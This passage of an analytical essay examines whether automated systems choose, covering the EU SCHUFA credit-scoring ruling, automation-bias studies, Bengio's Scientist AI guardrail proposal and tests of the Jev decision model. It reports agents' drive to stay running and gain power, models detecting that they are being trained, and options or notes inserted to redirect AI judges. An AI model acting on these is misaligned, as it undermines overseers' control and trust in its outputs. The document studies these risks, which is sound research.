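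The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, largely accepted the change to "necessary" but not the change of structure. In March 2026, the digital rights group EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the structural change from an early draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a compromise that keeps a prohibition with limited exemptions. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the right not to be subject to such decisions. Under its preamble, a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it, and should use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

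The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament should settle its own position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee text (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The existing Article 22 remains in force for now. Neither the Commission's wording nor the Council's May draft defines "decision" in that article, so the SCHUFA interpretation would presumably survive either version.

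### The same score as a decision and as advice

Under the ruling, SCHUFA's calculation counts as a decision only if the lender draws strongly on the score, so its legal status depends on what somebody else does with it. Suppose SCHUFA runs the same program on the same person's data three times and gets a score of 0.85 each time. It sends the first score to a bank whose software refuses everyone below 0.9. It sends the second to a bank where an employee reads the score along with payslips and a letter from the applicant's employer, and lends to about half of the applicants who score below 0.9. It sends the third to the person, who requested a copy out of curiosity and files it away. The first calculation is a decision under the ruling, the second looks more like advice, and the third is not a decision.

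This is awkward because SCHUFA may not know how a particular bank uses its scores, and a bank could turn the agency's advice into a decision by dismissing its loan officers. The Court also gave no figure for "strongly". A bank that follows low scores 99 times in 100 surely meets the condition, but it's unclear from the judgment whether 70 times would be enough.

The Wiesbaden finding also concerns only low scores. A bank might refuse almost every applicant with a low score but still examine every applicant with a high one. The score would then determine refusals but not approvals.

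### How often people depart from a score

The phrase "in almost all cases" came without a number, but there is one from another field. From 2014, Poland's employment offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff were free to change the profile, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015) found in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

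People who rarely depart from the score aren't necessarily deferring to it. Two loan officers could have identical records, each refusing 98 of 100 low-scoring applicants, even if one looks only at the score and the other reads every file and nearly always agrees with it. Only their decisions in cases where the score is wrong would show the difference.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) created such cases for *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard scale, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made twelve of the other forty wrong.

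| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. But this was an experiment with no patient at risk, and the run of correct suggestions at the start gave participants reason to trust the system.

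Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide whether to investigate a reported family. For a time, a software fault made the program display wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done. The staff were less likely to follow the program when the displayed score was wrong, although they couldn't see the correct one. Presumably they noticed that the wrong score didn't fit what the caller had told them or the family's records.

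It is not obvious why the hotline staff resisted errors better than the radiologists, who also had independent evidence in the mammogram. Whatever the reason, having a human in the process doesn't show how much the human contributes. The Court's test is at least based on the right factor, how strongly the outcome depends on the score. But a bank's rate of agreement with SCHUFA would be weak evidence of that dependence unless someone also checked what its employees do when SCHUFA is wrong.

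### Whether the scorer chose

The ruling makes SCHUFA answerable for the calculation. It doesn't establish whether SCHUFA's program chose anything. By the starting definition of a choice, the program did not, because it estimates how likely a person is to repay and doesn't compare granting the loan with refusing it. Watson's buzzing program, by contrast, did compare buzzing with staying silent. Someone who holds that machines only score can therefore accept the whole judgment, which offers no support for the view that machines choose.

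The ruling counts against the inference, which critics and companies might both draw, that a system that only scores people settles nothing. If a bank automatically refuses everyone who scores below 0.9, a score of 0.85 settles the application, because the bank has fixed everything else in advance.

It is harder to say who chose to refuse the applicant at such a bank. SCHUFA's statisticians chose which characteristics make people comparable, and the bank's managers chose the cut-off of 0.9, but they may never have heard of this applicant, and nobody weighed lending to her against refusing. One could say that the managers chose to refuse her when they chose the rule, as a person who sets a trap chooses to catch whatever walks into it. That seems right about responsibility but less convincing as a description of a choice about her. The refusal is then a decision that follows from several people's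 choices but is not itself a choice, and the law can still hold a company answerable for it.

Adding a loan officer doesn't necessarily change this. An officer who approves every refusal without opening the file has not evaluated the applicant. She may still have a reason, if she has found that the score predicts repayment better than she does. In that case she has made a real choice to trust the score, but she made it before this applicant applied.

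## Scientist AI: a proposal to weigh hypotheses without choosing

SCHUFA argued in its defence that it only supplied a probability and left the decision to its customers. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to build very capable AI with a similar division of labour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities but would not act.

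They worry about agents, systems that pursue goals in the world. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running and to gain power, and nobody yet knows how to specify goals that rule this out. They call agency "fundamentally about choice". On their account, an agent has intelligence, affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness, each to some degree. Having a goal means making an arbitrary choice between one outcome and its opposite. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained to classify X-rays has no such preference if training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it acquires one if the designers artificially count one class double. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and very few affordances, since it could only answer questions with probabilities.

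### Averaging over theories

The system has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories about what caused the data and gives each one a weight. By Bayes' rule, the weight is proportional to how probable the theory makes the data, multiplied by a prior that favours short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves the prior, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival must make the data 1,024 times as probable to get the same weight. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories by weight. Nobody could go through every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average.

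Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant proposes heating a tank, and three theories about the chemistry fit the plant's records (the figures are invented).

| Theory | Weight | Probability of a leak if the theory is true | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

Under theory A, the most probable of the three, the risk of a leak is 0.001. The weighted average over all three is 0.0436, more than forty times as high, and over nine-tenths of that comes from the theory with the lowest weight. A program that used only theory A would be right about the chemistry more often than not, but it would still endanger the plant by underestimating the risk of a leak.

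Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages this kind of picking. When several explanations fit the data equally well, a network can assign all its probability to one of them without getting a worse training score, and which one it favors is arbitrary. They also worry that when a safety instruction has several plausible readings, a program that settles on one may pick the reading with a loophole.

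Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail that checks the actions another AI system proposes. It would generate plausible interpretations of a safety rule, then estimate the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if this probability exceeded a threshold. If the threshold for a leak is 0.01, the average blocks heating the tank, whereas theory A alone would allow it.

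The designers also want every question to have exactly one correct probability, so that the system has no alternative answers to select from, including ones that would influence people. A question that assumes something impossible has no single correct probability. The probability of an answer given an assumption is the probability of both divided by the probability of the assumption, and when the divisor is zero, any number fits the definition. The guardrail should therefore reject such questions.

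### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. A Gates Foundation grant followed in August (LawZero, 2025). PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺* reports a joint commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany.

LawZero's main publication since then is a mathematical argument that such a system would be safe, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the argument, renames the core of the system the Predictor and adds two requirements for training it. The first is that the data must separate the fact that someone made a claim from whether the claim is true. A claim in the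 Flat Earth Society's FAQ, for example, enters the data as a record that the society made it, and the Predictor estimates separately whether it is true. This is meant to make the Predictor explain what people say, including their goals and lies, without imitating it. The second requirement is that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. A Predictor trained this way could forecast what an agent will do, or what its own forecast will cause. The paper describes these forecasts as "predictions about the world, not choices made to bring about a preferred outcome".

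Much of this is still a design. The 2026 paper states what the relabelling of the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. LawZero also lists a non-technical overview, in which a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator checks them. Another listed work is an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence of a text and asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Similar disturbances occur in some kinds of training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use them to detect that it is being trained. That would matter to anyone who hopes to predict a model's later behaviour from its behaviour in training.

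### Rudner, Jeffrey and Levi

Philosophers of science have long asked whether an inquirer can assign probabilities to hypotheses without accepting or rejecting any of them. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot. He starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. For example, one should want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The scientist therefore makes value judgements. The philosopher Audi explains that "qua" is important in Rudner's title because it implies that scientific work itself characteristically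 requires these judgements, not just that scientists happen to have values.

Wavell objects that Rudner shows this only for applied science, where people accept hypotheses for medical or social purposes. Richard Jeffrey went further in his 1956 reply. He granted that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists don't accept hypotheses at all. One hypothesis can bear on many different decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. The evidence that a batch of vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for vaccinating laboratory mice but not for vaccinating children, so there is no single answer to whether it is good enough. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report a probability and leave the people who act on it to consider how bad a mistake would be. Scientist AI is close to a machine version of the scientist he describes.

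Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to settle on a probability of 0.9 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so the scientist has still accepted something. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of confidence differs from accepting a statement about it, since someone can be fairly sure that it will rain without holding any view about a number. This answer seems right about private confidence but less so about a published figure, because somebody had to stop gathering data, trust a statistical model and write down 0.9.

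LawZero's mathematics has the same problem. With limited computing power, the Predictor only approximates the ideal probability. A statement such as "the ideal probability of a leak is below 0.01" is then uncertain too, so the Predictor can assign a probability to it, then to a statement about that probability, and so on. Bengio and colleagues end the series with a safety margin. The guardrail acts on the Predictor's estimate, but with a stricter threshold to allow for error. How wide to make the margin depends on how much a mistake would matter. This is Rudner's point, applied to the guardrail instead of the estimate.

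Isaac Levi disagreed with both. He held that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act, and only the second has to take practical consequences into account. Accepting an answer is a decision with its own cognitive aims, which are to avoid error and to gain information. In 1967 he turned this into a rule for cases where the basic possibilities are equally informative: the value of accepting an answer is its probability minus q times the share of the possibilities that it leaves open. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how willing the inquirer is to risk error to gain information. The table applies the rule to the patient with chest pain, for whom a strained muscle had a probability of 0.6, pneumonia 0.3 and a clot 0.1.

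| Answer | Probability | Share left open | Value if q = 1 | Value if q = 0.5 | Value if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Strain or pneumonia | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A bold inquirer concludes that the patient has a strain. A more cautious one rules out only the clot, and the most cautious one suspends judgement. All three assign the same probabilities to the diagnoses, and none has considered what a clot would do to the patient. This is probably the best case for choices about what is true, since the ranking of the diagnoses leaves open which answer to accept. A program could easily apply Levi's rule, though somebody would have to give it a value for q.

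*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* defends both replies and argues that Rudner's later supporters, especially Heather Douglas and Torsten Wilholt, have failed to refute them. But the two replies don't fit together very well. Levi's reply is about the aims that govern a scientist's acceptance of a hypothesis, and if Jeffrey is right, scientists don't accept hypotheses at all. On Levi's view, a scientist who only reports probabilities has left part of the work undone.

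### Whether anyone chooses what to believe

Levi's talk of deciding what to believe sounds odd to many people, because beliefs don't seem to be up to the believer. Descartes thought that in a sense they are. In the fourth of his *Meditations* (1641), he says that judging takes both the intellect, which presents an idea, and the will, which affirms it, denies it or holds back. He thought people err when they affirm what they don't clearly perceive, although they could have withheld their assent. If that is how judgement works, a machine with an intellect and no will could not judge. But Descartes adds that when he perceived something very clearly, he could not help judging it to be true, and he thought this no less free, so even for him assent doesn't always need an open alternative.

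The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in the early 1970s that nobody can believe at will. If a woman could, she would be able to acquire a belief whether or not it was true, and she would know this about herself. But to believe something is to take it to be true, so she could not regard a state she had produced regardless of the truth as her belief about how things are. She might hire a hypnotist or read only one side's newspapers, but these methods work only if she is no longer aware of what she has done.

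Pamela Hieronymi, an American philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that believing something means settling for oneself whether it is so. An offer of $1,000 for believing that it is raining would make the belief worth having, but the offer cannot settle whether it is raining because it has no bearing on the weather. Hieronymi still thinks that people are answerable for their beliefs, because a belief embodies the believer's own answer to a question, and others can ask for the reasons behind that answer. She therefore separates commitment from voluntary choice, which writers on machine judgement tend to conflate.

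If Williams and Hieronymi are right, at least some judgements about what is true don't require choosing among options. A doctor who sees an obvious clot on a scan judges that the patient has a clot, and could not have chosen to believe there was no clot. Weizenbaum would not use the word "judgment" for a process that could have only one outcome, but by that standard the doctor hasn't judged either. So the fact that evidence alone determines a machine's answer is no reason to deny that the machine judges.

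This helps Scientist AI less than one might expect. A system that gives three illnesses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 leaves open what is wrong with the patient, so it has not settled that question in Hieronymi's sense. One could say it has settled how probable each illness is, but this is Rudner's point again. Scientist AI might fall short of judgement because it doesn't reach a conclusion, whether or not reaching one would involve a choice.

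The evidence alone doesn't fully settle the probabilities either, because Bayes' rule gives a single answer only once somebody has supplied a prior. In this proposal the prior depends on a theory's length, which depends on the language the theory is written in. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose this language is an important question. As Angus would recognise, the calculation again rests on categories from outside it.

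### The selections that remain

Someone or something must still choose the questions. Users ask most of them, but training requires questions too, and Bengio and colleagues require that a substantial share of those concern possible harms. This doesn't push any answer in a preferred direction, but because computing power is limited, it affects where the Predictor's errors will be smallest. Someone decided that errors about harm matter more than errors about medieval trade, for example. For scientific research, the 2025 proposal adds a generator that suggests experiments for humans to run, favouring those that would best help researchers work out which theory is true. The generator evaluates options and returns some of them, which is much of what people usually mean by choosing an experiment.

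The system cannot average over every theory, so it must also select which ones to consider. A component called the Explainer proposes a small set of relevant statements for each question, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. A theory that never comes up gets no weight in the answer. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to a visually impaired person's search for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Finding one mountain doesn't show that there are no others. If theory C had never come up at the chemical plant, the average over A and B would have been 0.004 and the guardrail would have let the agent heat the tank. More computing time might have turned up theory C, so deciding when to stop can determine the outcome, as it did for MAI-DxO's tests.

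Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm is a normative decision for humans, and that designers must also set a threshold for how much risk to accept. The scale used to measure risk matters too. The 2026 guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by too much, compared with staying silent. (The odds are the probability that harm occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their logarithm.) On this scale, a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 counts about the same as a rise from 0.30 to 0.46, because both roughly double the odds, even though the second adds 160 times as much probability of harm. There may be good reasons to be this strict about rare harms, but they rest on judgements about what matters. The guardrail's designers also treat withholding an answer as the cautious option, and they admit that the threshold needs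 a separate analysis where silence is itself risky.

Some questions have more than one correct forecast. Suppose that if the system predicts a bank will fail, depositors will withdraw their money and it will fail, but if the system predicts the bank will survive, they will leave their money in and it will survive. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The 2025 proposal avoids the problem by having the system predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In the 2026 version, the Scaffold, which is the code around the Predictor, selects among such forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which has the lower predicted risk of harm.

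By the starting definition, this looks like a choice. The Scaffold compares two options and uses the comparison to settle which forecast it releases. The evaluation comes partly from the Predictor, which estimates the harm, and partly from the designers, who made low harm the criterion. Watson had a similar arrangement, with one program to rank answers and another to decide whether to buzz. LawZero's designers have moved the choices out of the Predictor to where people can inspect them, which may be well worth doing for safety. But the whole system still selects on the basis of an evaluation, and Bengio and colleagues say that it may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. If the Scaffold automatically blocks every action above the threshold, the CJEU's reasoning about SCHUFA would also suggest that the Predictor's number is already a decision.

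### Why a predictor might become an agent

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only predict will lose to systems that act. Customers want results, and a company that lets its system act will be faster than one that waits for a person to read each forecast. An agent may also be the better predictor, because it can select its own data, experiments and computations. Bengio and colleagues accept much of the commercial argument. They write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic AI, and that only global coordination can stop it. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of AI's benefits without agents.

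Users could also build an agent themselves by repeatedly asking the system what someone with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. A guardrail can refuse some of these questions, but the designers say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. LawZero's plans also include agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a design in which the Scaffold receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates each action's benefits and harms before the consequential ones go ahead.

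A subtler worry is that the Predictor itself might develop goals. If it sought accurate forecasts above all, it could improve them by making the world easier to predict. The proposal's answer is that training gives the Predictor no reason to do this. It learns from a fixed set of data, nobody selects among Predictors based on what happened after they answered, and it keeps no memory between questions. A theory that contained a hidden agenda would need a longer description and would tend to fit the data less well, so it would lose weight.

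The remaining risk is accidents, for which Bengio and colleagues prove a bound. They group Predictors by how far their probabilities are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million. The bound is low only if C and R are small enough, and nobody can compute either directly.

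To suggest that R is small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them as safe. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small mainly because the mistakes are assumed to be independent, which seems doubtful in practice. A single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce thousands of them at once. They would reply that their argument concerns hidden goals, not honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, but the users would come to the same harm either way. They propose testing for dangerous Predictors by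 training many separately and searching among those that are about equally accurate. Finding many dangerous ones would show that R is not small, though finding none would not prove that it is.

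## Jev: a model that gives every option a probability

LawZero's Predictor is still mostly a design, but programmers can already buy a system that estimates probabilities and leaves acting on them to something else. In September 2026, the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that takes a description of a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each. Jev writes no text because its output goes to other programs.

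### What the company calls a decision

A program sends Jev a "state", such as an email or a customer's record, and one or more questions. A question can ask for one option from a list, a grade on a scale, or the probability that a statement is true. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) reports Jev's answers for one support ticket, from a customer whose payouts kept failing and who had to pay two contractors by Friday. Of the four teams that could handle the ticket, Jev gave billing a probability of 0.97. It gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund.

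In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), calls such outputs "typed probabilistic decisions" and likens them to "smart if-statements". (An if-statement is a line of code that makes a program do one thing or another depending on a condition.) According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, a question with a list of options returns one selected option as well as the probabilities. So Jev scores, ranks and selects, but whether its selection determines what happens depends on the program that called it. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a refund example in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and the shop's own code then checks whether the customer is eligible and applies a limit. Jack & Jill, a recruitment marketplace, gives Jev a larger role by having it score 6,000 candidates for each job and passing only the top 2,000 to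 a second model. For the other 4,000, the score and the cut-off presumably determine the outcome, much as SCHUFA's score did at banks that refused nearly everyone below a limit.

TypeSafe AI also tells callers to do some of the weighing themselves. It advises them to ask only questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds. Someone who wants to rate a start-up, for example, should ask separately about its market, its technology and how it differs from competitors, then combine the answers with a formula. The formula determines how much a large market makes up for weak technology, so that part of the judging happens outside Jev.

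Along with the selected option comes a confidence score. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula, in which p is the highest probability and K the number of options:

confidence = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Confidence measures how far the top option's probability is above an even split. A top probability of 0.6 gives a confidence of 0.2 with two options and 0.47 with four. A caller who acts only when confidence exceeds 0.4 would therefore act with four options but not with two.

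### Luce's axiom and the copied option

The formula makes that effect of the list easy to see and to correct for. A less visible problem arises if the probabilities themselves depend on what else is on the list. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that limits how they may do so: the ratio between the probabilities of two options must be the same on every list that contains both. This is a form of "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the principle that a third option should not affect how two others compare. As Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, explain, Luce proved that probabilities above zero obey the axiom exactly when each option has a fixed positive strength v, and

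P(A) = v(A) / (the sum of v over all options on the list)

Language models usually turn their scores into probabilities with a formula of this form, called a softmax, but the scores may depend on the list.

Suppose a commuter takes the train with probability 0.6 and the red bus with probability 0.4. Their strengths could be 3 and 2. If a ferry with strength 1 opens, the probabilities become 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and the train is still one and a half times as likely as the bus. Suppose instead that the bus company adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in its paint. It also has strength 2, so the train's probability falls to 3/7, or about 0.43, and each bus has a probability of about 0.29. It is hard to believe that adding a bus of a different colour would reduce the train's probability by more than a quarter. The economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection of this kind in 1960.

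Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects avoids the problem. A chooser picks one feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this until one option is left. Suppose the commuter starts with "has room to work" 60% of the time, which leaves only the train, and with "stops outside the office" 40% of the time, which leaves both buses. The train keeps its 60% chance, and the buses get 20% each because no feature that matters separates them.

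The difference matters to any caller that uses a probability threshold. If a program acts on an option only when its probability is above 0.5, then after the blue bus appears it would still pick the train under Tversky's theory, but not under Luce's, even though the train would still rank first.

### What one more option does to Jev

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev against both predictions. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, materials and analysis before collecting data, and then made 299,463 calls to Jev. The texts came from three public datasets. BANKING77 and CLINC150 contain short messages labelled by what the writer might want, with 77 and 150 possible labels respectively, and AG News contains news items on four topics.

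For each text, the researchers had Jev select between the correct label and the wrong label it rated highest. They then added a third option, which was an unrelated topic, a random label from the same dataset, a label similar to one of the first two, or a paraphrase of the wrong one. Jev can answer the same question differently twice, so they repeated the calls and varied the order of the options to separate the effect of the new option from this noise. They measured the shifts on the 647 texts for which both original labels had a probability of at least 0.05.

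The shifts are measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of A against B are A's probability divided by B's, and a shift of 1 nat multiplies or divides them by about 2.72. Under Luce's axiom, adding an option would not shift the odds. On the two sets of messages, one added option typically shifted them by 0.20 to 0.52 nats, a factor of about 1.2 to 1.7. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted them by 0.20 to 0.23 nats.

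Most of these shifts left the top option in place. On BANKING77, the top option changed for 5–6% of the texts after most additions and for 15% after a paraphrase, compared with 1% when the researchers repeated the call. Accuracy hardly changed. The shifts matter more to callers who rely on the probabilities, since a shift of 0.3 nats turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.63 or 0.76.

The paraphrase served as the copied bus. The table shows average probabilities over 547 texts.

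| | Correct label | Strongest wrong label | Its paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Luce's prediction | 0.49 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The correct label kept almost all of its probability, as Tversky's theory predicts, but the two wrong labels split theirs unevenly. Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev treats a paraphrase as a partial substitute. The uneven split may not be a mistake, because one wording may fit the message better than the other. In a quarter of the texts, the paraphrase scored higher than the original.

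The shift kept growing as the list of options got longer. With unrelated labels as padding, it was 0.26 nats at four options and 1.02 nats at 255. A shift of 1.02 nats is enough to turn a probability of 0.70 into 0.46 or 0.86. Accuracy fell from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255. Adding up to 128 other questions to the same call had practically no effect, so the dependence is limited to options within the same question.

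### Scoring options together or apart

The researchers could remove the dependence by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option and taking the one with the highest probability of "yes", but this gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. With 128 options, this method was right 69% of the time, compared with 85% when Jev was given the whole list. A plausible reason is that "yes" can be the right answer for several options. The message "my card still hasn't come" fits both "card is late" and "card is lost", and a system that considers the two together can work out which fits better.

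The loss doesn't seem inevitable, though. Teng and colleagues trained two language models to score each option without access to the others. On lists of 2 to 20 options, these models were right 79.5% and 78.0% of the time, compared with 80.4% and 77.9% when the same models were trained to read the whole list. So a system can select accurately by scoring its options separately and comparing only the final scores. Jev's yes-or-no answers may have done worse because TypeSafe did not train them for this use, but the company has not published its training data or architecture. For long lists, *Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes the company's procedure, which first scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice.

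Reading the options together can also cause serious errors. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, gave Laya, a small open model of the same type, a customer's question about the interest rate on a credit card. With four options, Laya gave the correct one a probability of 0.91 and "ATM locator" 0.03. When the researchers added five paraphrases of "ATM locator", the correct option fell to 0.17. If Laya had satisfied Luce's axiom and given each paraphrase the same strength as the original, the correct option would have fallen only to about 0.79, so the repetition also made the wrong answer stronger relative to the correct one.

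Someone could exploit this deliberately. Teng and colleagues added an option whose text named another option as the correct one. This redirected between 3% and 55% of the decisions of models that read the options together, but none when the model scored each option separately.

### Rating scales and judging other models

Other papers from the same autumn looked at how the probabilities become a selected answer. In *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Jev and eight similar models on 36 rating tasks, such as grading how toxic a text is. The models used too few of the grades. By a count that is higher when grades are used more evenly, the selected answers used only 60–76% as many grades as the correct answers did. On four tasks with unordered categories, the figure was 87–102%. On one 14-level toxicity scale, where each level was correct about equally often,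 Jev put 66% of the texts on a single level.

For most of the models, the average probabilities were spread much more widely than the selected answers, so part of the narrowing happens when an answer is selected. Suppose that for each of 100 essays a model gives grade 3 a probability of 0.4, and grades 2 and 4 a probability of 0.3 each. If it always returns the most probable grade, it awards 100 threes, although its probabilities imply about 40. Drawing each grade at random according to its probability would restore the spread. But if the probabilities are right, random drawing would grade only about 34 essays correctly, while always returning the most probable grade would get about 40 right. Which rule is better depends on whether the caller cares more about grading each essay correctly or about matching the overall distribution, and that can't be determined from the ranking.

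Developers also use language models to judge which of several AI-written answers is best. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 decision models with four judges that generate text. Five of the 14, including Jev, did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did without reasoning first. On JudgeBench, a test that often requires checking whether an answer is correct, Jev was right 82% of the time and GPT-5.6 with reasoning 93%. Jev reached 91% when Subramanian gave it a reference answer that GPT-5.6 had written. A comparison of two small models suggests that Jev trailed because it did not reason first. The decision model Kev-4B got at most 68% without a reference answer, while the ordinary language model it was built on got 84% when it had time to reason.

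So these models evaluate their options without much of what people call deliberation, and some are easy to sway. When a note to the evaluator was added to the worse answer, Jev reversed 23% of its correct verdicts, while none of the four text-generating judges reversed more than 2.3%. Callers can make up for some of the weaknesses by setting a confidence threshold and sending cases that fall below it to another model. When a decision model passed the 17% of cases it was least confident about to Claude Opus 5.5, the pair matched Opus alone on one of the benchmarks. This works only if confidence tracks accuracy, and the results on that are mixed. Subramanian found Jev better calibrated than any other judge in the comparison, but *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that such models can often identify the most likely outcome while greatly overstating its probability.

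### Whether a chooser has to be consistent

Jev's scores depend on the alternatives, so in this respect Jev resembles someone comparing options more than an instrument, such as a thermometer, measuring them one at a time. But a comparison should respond to what is relevant, and neither an unrelated news topic nor the order of the list has any bearing on whether a customer's card is late or lost. Jev's sensitivity to both therefore looks like a fault in the comparison. For example, an added label similar to the wrong answer had nearly twice the effect when it came first.

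Violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives can't by themselves show that Jev doesn't choose, because people violate this axiom too. Suppose shoppers are divided between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. Adding a third camera that is worse than the expensive one but costs the same tends to increase sales of the expensive one, although hardly anyone buys the third. Rajput and colleagues did not test options of this kind. Jev did show another effect seen in people, in which a new option takes its share mainly from the option it resembles. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found signs of the same effect in language models acting as judges, though some of it may come from differences between the prompts. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested language models on six axioms of rational choice, and they satisfied independence of irrelevant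 alternatives least.

Some violations aren't faults. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that what a person should choose can depend on the menu. In an example of the kind he used, a dinner guest who would like an apple finds one left in the bowl and politely takes nothing. If there had been two, the guest would have taken one. The second apple reverses the guest's preference between an apple and nothing, even though the guest would eat only one. The guest is following a sensible rule against taking the last one. A menu can also carry information. Someone might accept a new acquaintance's invitation to tea, but go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine.

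Some of Jev's sensitivity may be of this reasonable kind. If a caller adds "card is lost" to a list that already has "card is late", it makes sense to read "late" more narrowly than before, because the caller evidently wants to keep the two apart. This could explain part of the effect of similar labels, but not the effect of unrelated ones. It's also unclear how well Jev interprets what callers mean. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) found that Jev and similar models can follow an option's name even when the caller has defined it differently. The company's guarantee that Jev always returns an option of the permitted type doesn't cover this.

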